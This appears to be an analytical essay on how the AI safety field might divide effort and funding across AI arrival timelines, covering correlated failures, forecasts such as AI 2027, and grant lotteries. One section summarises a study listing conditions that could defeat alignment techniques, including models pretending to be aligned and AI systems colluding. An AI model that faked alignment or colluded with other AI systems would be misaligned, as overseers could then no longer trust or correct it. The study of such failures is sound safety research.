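If one success is enough and a solution is worth 10 units of good, the independent approaches have an expected value of 8.75 units and the correlated ones 5. But if each success added 10 units, both sets would have an expected value of 15. Although the correlated approaches would produce either 30 units or nothing, a planner who cares only about the average would have no reason to prefer the independent ones.

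Real approaches usually share some assumptions and differ in others. Suppose three approaches share an assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and all three fail if it is. If the assumption is right, each fails independently 37.5 per cent of the time, so each fails half the time overall. The overall chance that all three fail is about 24 per cent. A fourth approach of the same kind cuts this to 22 per cent, and adding more can never bring it below 20 per cent. A fourth approach that fails 70 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts it to 17 per cent, so it is the better addition despite failing more often.

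### Do alignment techniques fail together?

In engineering, "defence in depth" means combining safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use an example to explain why it matters whether alignment techniques have the same weaknesses. Ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they were fully correlated.

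They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance that safety requires.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other ways.
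- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Models apply their alignment training in dangerous ways when they meet new situations.

For each pair, Dung and Mai judged whether the condition could plausibly make the technique fail.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 | 0 |
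| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weak AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |
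| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |

The three techniques at the top are the easiest to adopt, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. All five conditions that could make human feedback fail could also make the other two fail, so adding them to human feedback removes none of its weaknesses. The last condition on the list, dangerous behaviour in new situations, could make every technique except Scientist AI fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because that condition is the only one that could make both fail. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on whether developers can combine them, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

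These scores are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques, which makes overlap easier to find. They also counted each condition equally and did not estimate how likely any of them is, so readers can't derive a probability of joint failure from the table. Some scores are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. For example, they list iterated amplification in their summary as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

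The result applies only partly to scenarios, because safeguards can protect the same AI system at the same time, whereas transformative AI can't arrive both early and late. A plan that works only in 2045 can't make up for a failure in 2028, but it does mean that somebody will have prepared if transformative AI arrives in 2045 instead. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and each of three teams prepares for one of them. If all three choose early arrival, there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody has prepared for what happens. If one team chooses late arrival, somebody is always prepared. On average 1.5 teams do useful work in both cases, so spreading them helps only if the first prepared team matters more than a second or third.

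One of the seven conditions, extreme or sudden progress, is close to being a scenario itself. It could defeat at least four of the techniques, so a field that had planned only for steady progress could lose several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. That advice suits scenarios well, because if a small team is already working on an unlikely kind of AI, the field can expand that work if the evidence starts to favor that kind.

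### The argument for uncorrelated bets

*Uncorrelated Bets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charitable movement should accept a somewhat lower expected value in return for bets that don't all fail together. It borrows the idea from investing. Suppose each year Tesla shares have a 95 per cent chance of growing tenfold and a 5 per cent chance of becoming worthless, while Google shares are equally likely to double or stay the same. Each dollar in Tesla has an expected value of $9.50 after a year, compared with $1.50 for Google. But an investor who puts everything into Tesla every year has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of having any money left after a century.

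The essay refers readers to the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Under this rule, an investor who can redivide her money every year would put about 94 per cent into Tesla and 6 per cent into Google. Even in the essay's example, therefore, the best portfolio is heavily concentrated, with a small reserve that prevents ruin.

One commenter replied that investors can reinvest their profits, but most charitable spending helps its beneficiaries directly and brings no money back. A risk-neutral funder should therefore choose the bets with the highest expected value, even if they are correlated, unless the aim is to build up the movement's own resources. Another commenter answered that people and reputation do compound, because good people and a good reputation attract more of both.

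A third reader added the premise that an option may disappear if nobody funds it. Suppose a funder has $1 million to give this year and another $1 million next year. A project on the early scenario does 10 units of good per $1 million. A team working on the late scenario does only 6, but there is an even chance that new evidence will raise this to 30 next year. Without a grant now, the team will close. Funding the early project twice does 20 units of good. Funding the late team now and the better option next year has an expected value of 6 + (0.5 × 30) + (0.5 × 10) = 26 units. Even a funder who is not averse to risk should support the late team if the chance of such evidence is above 20 per cent.

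The same reader pointed out that refusing to fund one group may also tell founders that there is no point in starting similar ones.

Shared assumptions can be hard for a funder to see. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said its climate fund chooses approaches that matter most when others fail. The essay's author replied that the fund still assumed the goal was to limit climate change, and left out helping people adapt to it. The commenter also cited Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund as an attempt to avoid correlated bets by using many independent grantmakers. But all of them relied on money from one source, and the fund closed when FTX collapsed.

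### What the field could lose after a missed date

The possibility of going bust also weakens the case for putting short timelines first, which assumes that people can turn to the late scenario once the early date passes. In the example of 500 people and two equally likely dates, everyone should start on the early date if work in the second decade is fully useful. If the field lost half of its people and influence in that decade because of a missed date, only 375 should start on the early date. If it lost 80 per cent, 300 should.

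Ord writes most fully about the loss of credibility. In his Forethought essay of March 2026, he warned that when a named year passes without incident, people may dismiss those who named it and the community around them. He expected some of this in 2027, because so many media outlets had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction. Even when academics mean a year as their median estimate, he thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

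Seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were later. Reports often left out that distinction. For example, the Japanese technology editor Isshiki recalled a bold prediction of AGI in 2027 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* and described the group's next model as a delay of about four years. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged in February 2026 that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, and moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032.

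On 10 November 2026 the group moved its forecast back to 2027. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, its forecasters now all think an AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive that year, unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The main reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. If 2027 passes without such a system, the group will not be able to say that it meant the year only as an illustration.

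Critics said that titling the scenario "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Defenders replied that no other title would have attracted as much attention, and one reader thought "AI 2029" would have been no safer if progress was ordinary. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

Whether naming a date is worthwhile depends on how much influence the field would gain if AI came early and lose if it came late, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose naming a date would raise the field's influence by 20 per cent if AI came early, but halve it if AI came late. With a 25 per cent chance of early arrival and equal stakes in both cases, the expected gain is 5 per cent and the expected loss is 37.5 per cent. If the loss from late arrival were only 5 per cent, the expected loss would be less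 than 4 per cent and naming the date would be worthwhile.

Some officials dismissed the warnings before any predicted date had passed. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), he argued that these narratives depended on one leading model suddenly racing ahead to AGI, whereas several companies were competing closely. His argument counted at most against a fast takeoff by a single leader, and he acknowledged that the situation could change. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". If a predicted date passed without the scenario arriving, such officials would have a better argument than they had in 2025.

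The warnings may also do harm before the predicted date. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. The companies were making similar claims themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of this effect came from the warnings.

Donors could lose interest for the same reasons as officials. Someone who gave because the scenario seemed three years away may feel misled in the fourth year, or decide that the matter is no longer urgent. If the date passes because AI progress has stalled, donors who hold AI shares will also have less to give.

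### Work that nobody began

Other losses are harder to see because they consist of work that was never done. Ord says he hesitated to write *The Precipice* because AGI might be too close, and he now often meets people who work on the largest risks because they read it. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not understand at the time. Hundreds of people now work in that field. If Dafoe had planned only for the next three years, he might have chosen something else, and nobody would have noticed that the field was missing.

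The field can easily cope if one student skips a doctorate because they expect the scenario to arrive soon. If nearly every student does the same and the scenario doesn't arrive by the expected date, the field will have few professors, and money can't quickly produce more.

A shared bet on an early date can also produce policies that backfire later. Ord's example is the American export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. They may preserve an American lead if transformative AI comes soon, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035 China would have had 13 years to do so, and Ord thinks the controls may well have helped it get ahead by then. On political alliances, he similarly advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power today.

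### Does a missed date refute the warning?

A warning about an unlikely but grave event can be right even if the event never happens. Ord imagines a mayor who is told by experts that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't. If it doesn't erupt, the mayor was lucky, and the experts were not necessarily wrong.

When a predicted event doesn't happen, forecasters should lose more trust the more likely they said it was. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Shlegeris as giving a chance of "maybe 20%" that misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally within a year. Suppose an observer thinks this figure and a sceptic's 1 per cent are equally likely to be right. If nothing happens, Bayes' rule lowers the observer's trust in the 20 per cent figure from 50 to 45 per cent.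 If the forecast had been 90 per cent, trust in it would have dropped to 9 per cent. If forecasters repeated the 20 per cent figure every year for ten years and nothing happened, trust in it would fall to about 11 per cent.

This defence therefore works much better for people who call early arrival a serious possibility than for those who call it likely. It also depends on listeners remembering the stated probability, and Ord doubts that most do. Some people never took the warnings seriously. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why protesters against data centres and campaigners against extinction seemed so disconnected, the audience laughed. One audience is slight evidence, but a missed date can't do much damage to the field's credibility among people who already dismiss it.

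Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. A forecaster who names a late date to avoid embarrassment can also lose credibility, and the consequences are much worse if people believed that date.

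thezvi puts the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan that needs more time than that is a bad one, and so is a plan that has no fallback if events take longer.

The date could also pass without the scenario arriving because people heeded the warning. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it would not be proved wrong if companies or governments slowed AI down and the scenario did not arrive in 2027. Many people would probably still see a failed prediction. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, though it puts the chance of the company's forecast coming true at around 6 per cent. It also says it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted what should happen along the way, which would let observers check whether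 AI was on course before a slowdown began.

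## Ways to spread effort across scenarios

If the field divides its effort, somebody will be prepared whichever date turns out to be right. But each person chooses only her own job and each funder controls only its own budget, so a good division needs a method. At least six methods are available, and they require different things of their users.

| Method | What people need to know | Who has to act | How it can fail |
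|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a count of effort by scenario | What each project is worth at each date | Organisations that report honestly, and someone to check | People change their labels and not their work |
| Treat grants as one portfolio | How fast returns diminish in each scenario | Large funders | One funder's mistake affects the whole portfolio |
| Divide work by comparative advantage | Their own skills and position | Individuals and career advisers | The split depends on who happens to be in the field |
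| Choose a scenario at random | The best split | Individuals | Everyone uses the same wrong odds |
| Draw lots among good proposals | Which proposals are good enough | Funders | The winners resemble the applicants |
| Do work that helps in several scenarios | How much value the work keeps in each | Individuals and funders | The work fits no scenario well |

### Counting effort

A useful count would include trainees and planned hires, and would record what kind of AI each project assumes and how much of the project's value would remain at different dates. A team of four whose work would be fully useful in 2028 and half as useful in 2036 would count as four people for 2028 and two for 2036, so the totals across dates could exceed the number of people in the field.

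Labels become unreliable once money depends on them. Suppose 380 researchers work on the early scenario and 20 on the late one, and a funder announces extra money for the late one. If 60 of the 380 relabel their work as preparation for late arrival without changing it, the count will be 320 to 80. One more researcher will then seem to do only 1.3 times as much good on the late scenario as on the early one, when the true figure is still 6.3. The organisers could reduce this problem by collecting answers before funders announce their priorities, and by asking outsiders to score a random sample of projects based on their output.

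A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* wanted the community to publish an agreed strategy, with rough estimates from several respected people, that clearly shows where they disagree. Showing the disagreement may be the most valuable part, because if everyone planned around one estimate, they would all share its errors.

### Funding a portfolio

A large funder can correct an imbalance without persuading hundreds of people to move. The best-documented precedent is worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving's policy for dividing money between causes. Karnofsky (2016) explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification*, when he was helping to run the organisation under its former name. He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that farm animals matter nearly as much as people. His rough guess was that, past a certain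 point, spending ten times as much on one cause would achieve only about twice as much.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose also that spending the whole budget on one worldview does only twice as much good as spending a tenth of it there. If a tenth of the budget does X good in each of the ordinary nine, dividing the budget equally does 5X + 9X = 14X, while putting everything into the best worldview does 2 × 5X = 10X. Concentrating would be better only if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others.

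An equal division is not ideal either. If a tenfold increase in spending always doubled the results, the funder should give about 53 per cent to the best worldview and 5 per cent to each of the others, which would achieve 15.7X. Under the same assumption, 331 of the 400 researchers should work on the early scenario and 69 on the late one.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which updates Karnofsky's essay, lists four worldviews, focused on global health, preventing global catastrophes, scientific progress and helping animals. Every AI takeover scenario falls under preventing global catastrophes, so the policy does not require Coefficient to spread its money among those scenarios.

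The reason for diversifying that Coefficient finds most compelling doesn't apply to timelines either. Coefficient doubts that any common scale can measure the good done under different moral views. But people who expect AI at different dates can still agree completely about what matters, so a funder can compare their plans on one scale. The case for a portfolio of scenarios therefore depends on diminishing returns and on being ready to change course.

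Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with informed feedback from one to three colleagues, and expected further staff to add much less. A funder could likewise make one grantmaker responsible for late arrival, so that someone would already know the people and projects in that area if new evidence made it more important. Coefficient had only three grant investigators on its technical safety team in late 2025, so assigning one to late arrival would have taken a third of them.

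Fixed budgets create a different problem. Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that the best available grants change from year to year. Suppose a funder gives the early and late scenarios $10 million each every year. In the first year, another $1 million would do 6 units of good on the early scenario, and taking $1 million from the late one would lose 2. In the second year, the figures are reversed. Moving $1 million from the late scenario to the early one in the first year, and the same amount the other way in the second, would gain 4 units for each scenario over the two years.

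Sempere acknowledges that Coefficient's real system is probably more sophisticated, and that letting the budgets trade could fix the flaw. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of grants in different areas directly, although he calls such estimates "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future. Funders who split their budgets by timeline could also save late-arrival money in a year with few good proposals, though they would have less time to wait with early-arrival money.

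*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* derives a case for diversifying from a minimax rule, which judges a choice by how badly it could turn out. A funder who cares only about the average result has no reason to accept that rule and would divide the money only as far as diminishing returns justify.

Small donors do not need to diversify. Karnofsky thought diversifying made no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, who could support one cause without exhausting its best opportunities.

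### Covering the assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) proposed judging a line of research partly by whether it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. These include assumptions about how closely future AI will resemble today's systems, whether people should specify a safety goal directly or have the AI learn it from data, and whether a single system or many separate parts would be easier to make safe.

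Krakovna thought too few people were studying AI built from separate parts, less popular learning algorithms, and systems moderately similar to existing ones. She valued the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. She also suggested that funders filter proposals for quality and then choose among the remaining ones by lottery.

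A portfolio can cover every assumption without giving each the same number of researchers. If returns are logarithmic, each assumption should receive a share of researchers equal to its share of total importance. McAleese counted 8 people in agent foundations, 1.3 per cent of his technical total, which would be the right number if the area had 1.3 per cent of the importance. People who consider it ten times as important would want about 80. The portfolio approach shows where to look for gaps, but somebody still has to judge how many researchers each assumption deserves.

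A 2026 call for more diverse AI safety funding went further than Krakovna. It argued that when money is plentiful, a funder's main danger becomes missing good projects that do not fit its usual tests, rather than paying for bad ones. Grant applications favour work that people can specify in advance, so funders may overlook projects whose value appears only once they are under way. Its proposals included giving small budgets to many independent grantmakers, recruiting new ones from unfamiliar backgrounds, and reviewing each experiment after 6 to 12 months to expand the successful ones.

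Independent grantmakers could notice projects that a central team would miss. But a review within a year suits work with quick results, and work on a treaty or a new approach to alignment may have little to show by then. A strict review would push money back towards short projects. The call also gives no way to tell a promising experiment from a poor one beforehand, which matters if unusual proposals multiply faster than people who can assess them.

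### Dividing work by comparative advantage

People who share a forecast can do better by preparing for different dates. Delaney notes that governance work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, while American policy work matters on nearly all of them. Policy work in China or in middle powers, and efforts to grow the safety community, are better suited to medium or long timelines. Forethought follows the same principle in advising experienced researchers to lean towards earlier dates than funders do.

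Suppose a company researcher can do 4 units of work a year on the early scenario or 2 on the late one, while a student can do 0.5 on the early scenario or 2 on the late one. If both split their time equally, they do 2.25 units on the early scenario and 2 on the late one. If the researcher works only on the early scenario and the student only on the late one, they do 4 units on the early scenario and still do 2 on the late one.

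People can use this method without a central planner or agreement about dates, as long as they have a fair idea of what they do well. However, the split depends on who is in the field. If 340 of the 400 people were established researchers and 60 were students, the method would put 340 on the early scenario and 60 on the late one, while the best split under logarithmic returns is 300/100. Forty established researchers should then join the students on the late scenario, preferably those who would lose the least by switching, but someone would first have to count the people working on each scenario to find out that they are needed there.

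People may also misjudge their position because they fear regret. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake. Someone who can easily picture AI making years of her work obsolete may avoid a slow project even if it has the higher expected value. If she chooses a quick project, she will never see what the slow one would have achieved. Ord wants people to consider slow projects such as developing alternatives to current alignment methods and designing institutions for a world with little work left for humans.

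Funders can also match their investments to the scenario they are preparing for. Forethought expects shares in today's leading AI companies to be worth most if AI comes early, because a later arrival leaves more time for a crash or for rivals to overtake those companies. A funder preparing for a late arrival should therefore hold much of its money in other assets.

### Choosing at random

Researchers who all have the same skills and beliefs can divide themselves between scenarios at random. Suppose 400 people each choose the early scenario with probability 0.75, for example by drawing a playing card and working on the late scenario only if it is a spade. The expected split is 300/100, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 9. In about 95 per cent of cases, between 283 and 317 people will choose the early scenario. On average, missing the best split does only about as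 much harm as losing half a researcher.

Nobody has to talk to anyone else. People who draw a spade sacrifice nothing, because at a 300/100 split, one more person does equal good on either scenario.

The method requires the right odds, which come from the best split. That split depends on both how likely each scenario is and how fast returns diminish. If everyone used 0.9 when 0.75 was right, the expected split would be 360/40, and the field would need 39 more researchers in the same proportions to make up for the error. Independent errors do less harm. If half the people used 0.6 and half used 0.9, the expected split would still be 300/100.

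Newcomers' odds of choosing each scenario should account for how the field is already split. If 400 new people joined a field split 380/20, the best split of all 800 would be 600/200. The early scenario would need 220 of the newcomers, so each should choose it with a probability of 0.55.

Sempere criticises a related proposal in ethics, that a person with 20 per cent credence in a moral theory should follow it in 20 per cent of cases. He argues that she would value the same things inconsistently from one decision to the next. A researcher who drew a new card every year would have a similar problem, and would also lose time whenever she switched scenarios. These objections are weak if each person draws once and keeps the result.

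A random choice also doesn't account for talent, so it makes most sense for people who would be about equally good at either kind of work. Even these people might redraw until they got the answer they wanted, or find that employers were hiring for only one scenario.

### Drawing lots for grants

Funders can use a partial lottery, which doesn't require anyone to choose a career by chance. Reviewers reject weak proposals and then draw lots among some or all of the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began doing this in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation followed in 2017 with a scheme that selects 30 to 50 projects from about 500 applications a year, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*.

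Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that most of them agreed with random selection. It also describes a more limited use of lotteries at the Swiss National Science Foundation, where panels drew lots only for applications close to the funding line that they could not otherwise separate (8 of 134). Some panel members had reservations, but acceptance grew.

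The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has published more detailed results. It introduced a lottery for its small grants in 2022, and about 60 per cent of applicants in each round have passed the quality check. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports these changes:

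| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in a round | about 600 | over 1,100 in the latest |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Awards to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London institutions, or independent | 85% | 87% |

Asian researchers' share of awards rose by the same 6 points as their share of applications, so most of the change seems to come from who applied rather than how the Academy chose among them. More applicants also mean more reviewing, which offsets some of the time the lottery saves. The Academy does not yet know whether the lottery has led to better or more varied research, and it has extended the trial to 2028.

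*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that a lottery open to every good proposal can fund one while rejecting another that is clearly stronger. If 60 proposals enter and the funder can afford 20, even the best has a two-in-three chance of being rejected. Funders can avoid most of this problem by accepting the clear winners first and drawing lots only among the proposals they cannot rank. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* says that relying less on expert judgement could also damage public trust in research funding.

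A lottery would remove a funder's preferences among acceptable AI safety proposals, but it would not change the mix of proposals submitted. If 90 of 100 acceptable proposals concerned language models, about 90 per cent of the winners would too. A funder who wanted a different mix would have to hold a separate draw for each scenario and decide in advance how many grants each should get. Reviewers can also reintroduce the funder's preferences during the quality check if they set a higher bar for unfamiliar ideas.

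*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* sketches a trial in British health research that would decide some acceptable proposals by lottery and others by the usual committee, then compare the benefit to patients per pound spent. AI safety has no comparable measure of benefit, so a trial there could show whether a lottery funds work based on a wider range of assumptions, but probably not whether it makes AI safer.

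### Work that helps in several scenarios

Some work avoids the choice between scenarios because it is useful at more than one date. Training an official to understand AI, for example, could help in 2028 or 2040. Such work is usually less tailored to any one scenario. A plan meant to last until 2040 can't name most of the companies, officials and techniques that a crisis plan for 2027 could.

Suppose there are two possible scenarios. A specialised project does 4 units of good in its own scenario and none in the other, while a general project does equal good in either. One specialised project for each scenario guarantees 4 units. Two general projects do better only if each does more than 2 units, half as much as a specialised project. With three scenarios and three projects, the threshold falls to a third. It rises if specialised projects also do some good outside their own scenarios, as Greenblatt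 expects of work for short timelines.

A planner can choose general work without knowing the best split across scenarios, but it is hard to check whether work is general. Almost any researcher can describe her work as useful on all timelines, and a funder who rewards such claims will hear more of them. The funder would do better to ask her what she would do differently if she were sure of an early date, and then of a late one. If nothing would change, the work may suit both, or she may not have thought about either.

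### Correcting too far

A funder can spread its money across so many areas that none gets enough to support a team. Suppose it has $10 million, and ten neglected areas each need $2 million for a functioning team. An equal split would give each area $1 million, which is too little for any of them. The funder could instead support teams in five areas, leaving the other five empty until more money arrives.

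Funders can also use rarity to excuse weak work. At 380/20, a late project can be up to 6.3 times weaker than an early one and still deserve the money. At 340/60, it can be only 1.9 times weaker, and at 300/100 it has to be at least as good. A funder who still applies the 6.3-times allowance after the shortage has ended will keep funding poor projects. Funders should also ask why an area is empty. If several teams tried it separately and gave up, that is a good reason for caution, but if they left because one prominent person did, the area may deserve another attempt.

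Advice to diversify can also cause herding. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the field should do more to prepare for AI arriving early, and Ord now worries that it may be doing too much. Many things besides such advice shortened people's timelines, but the change shows how quickly a correct claim that work is neglected can go out of date. Most respondents to the 2026 Summit survey wanted more effort on preventing takeover by humans, but they didn't say how many more people should work on it.

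A call for people should therefore specify how many are needed. If half of the 380 people on the early scenario answered a general appeal to work on the late one, the split would become 190/210, and one more person would then do 3.3 times as much good on the early scenario as on the late one. If the appeal instead gave the number needed, 80, and each of the 380 moved with a probability of 21 per cent, about 80 would move, give or take 8. A funder could set a firmer limit by offering 80 places and closing the call when they were full.
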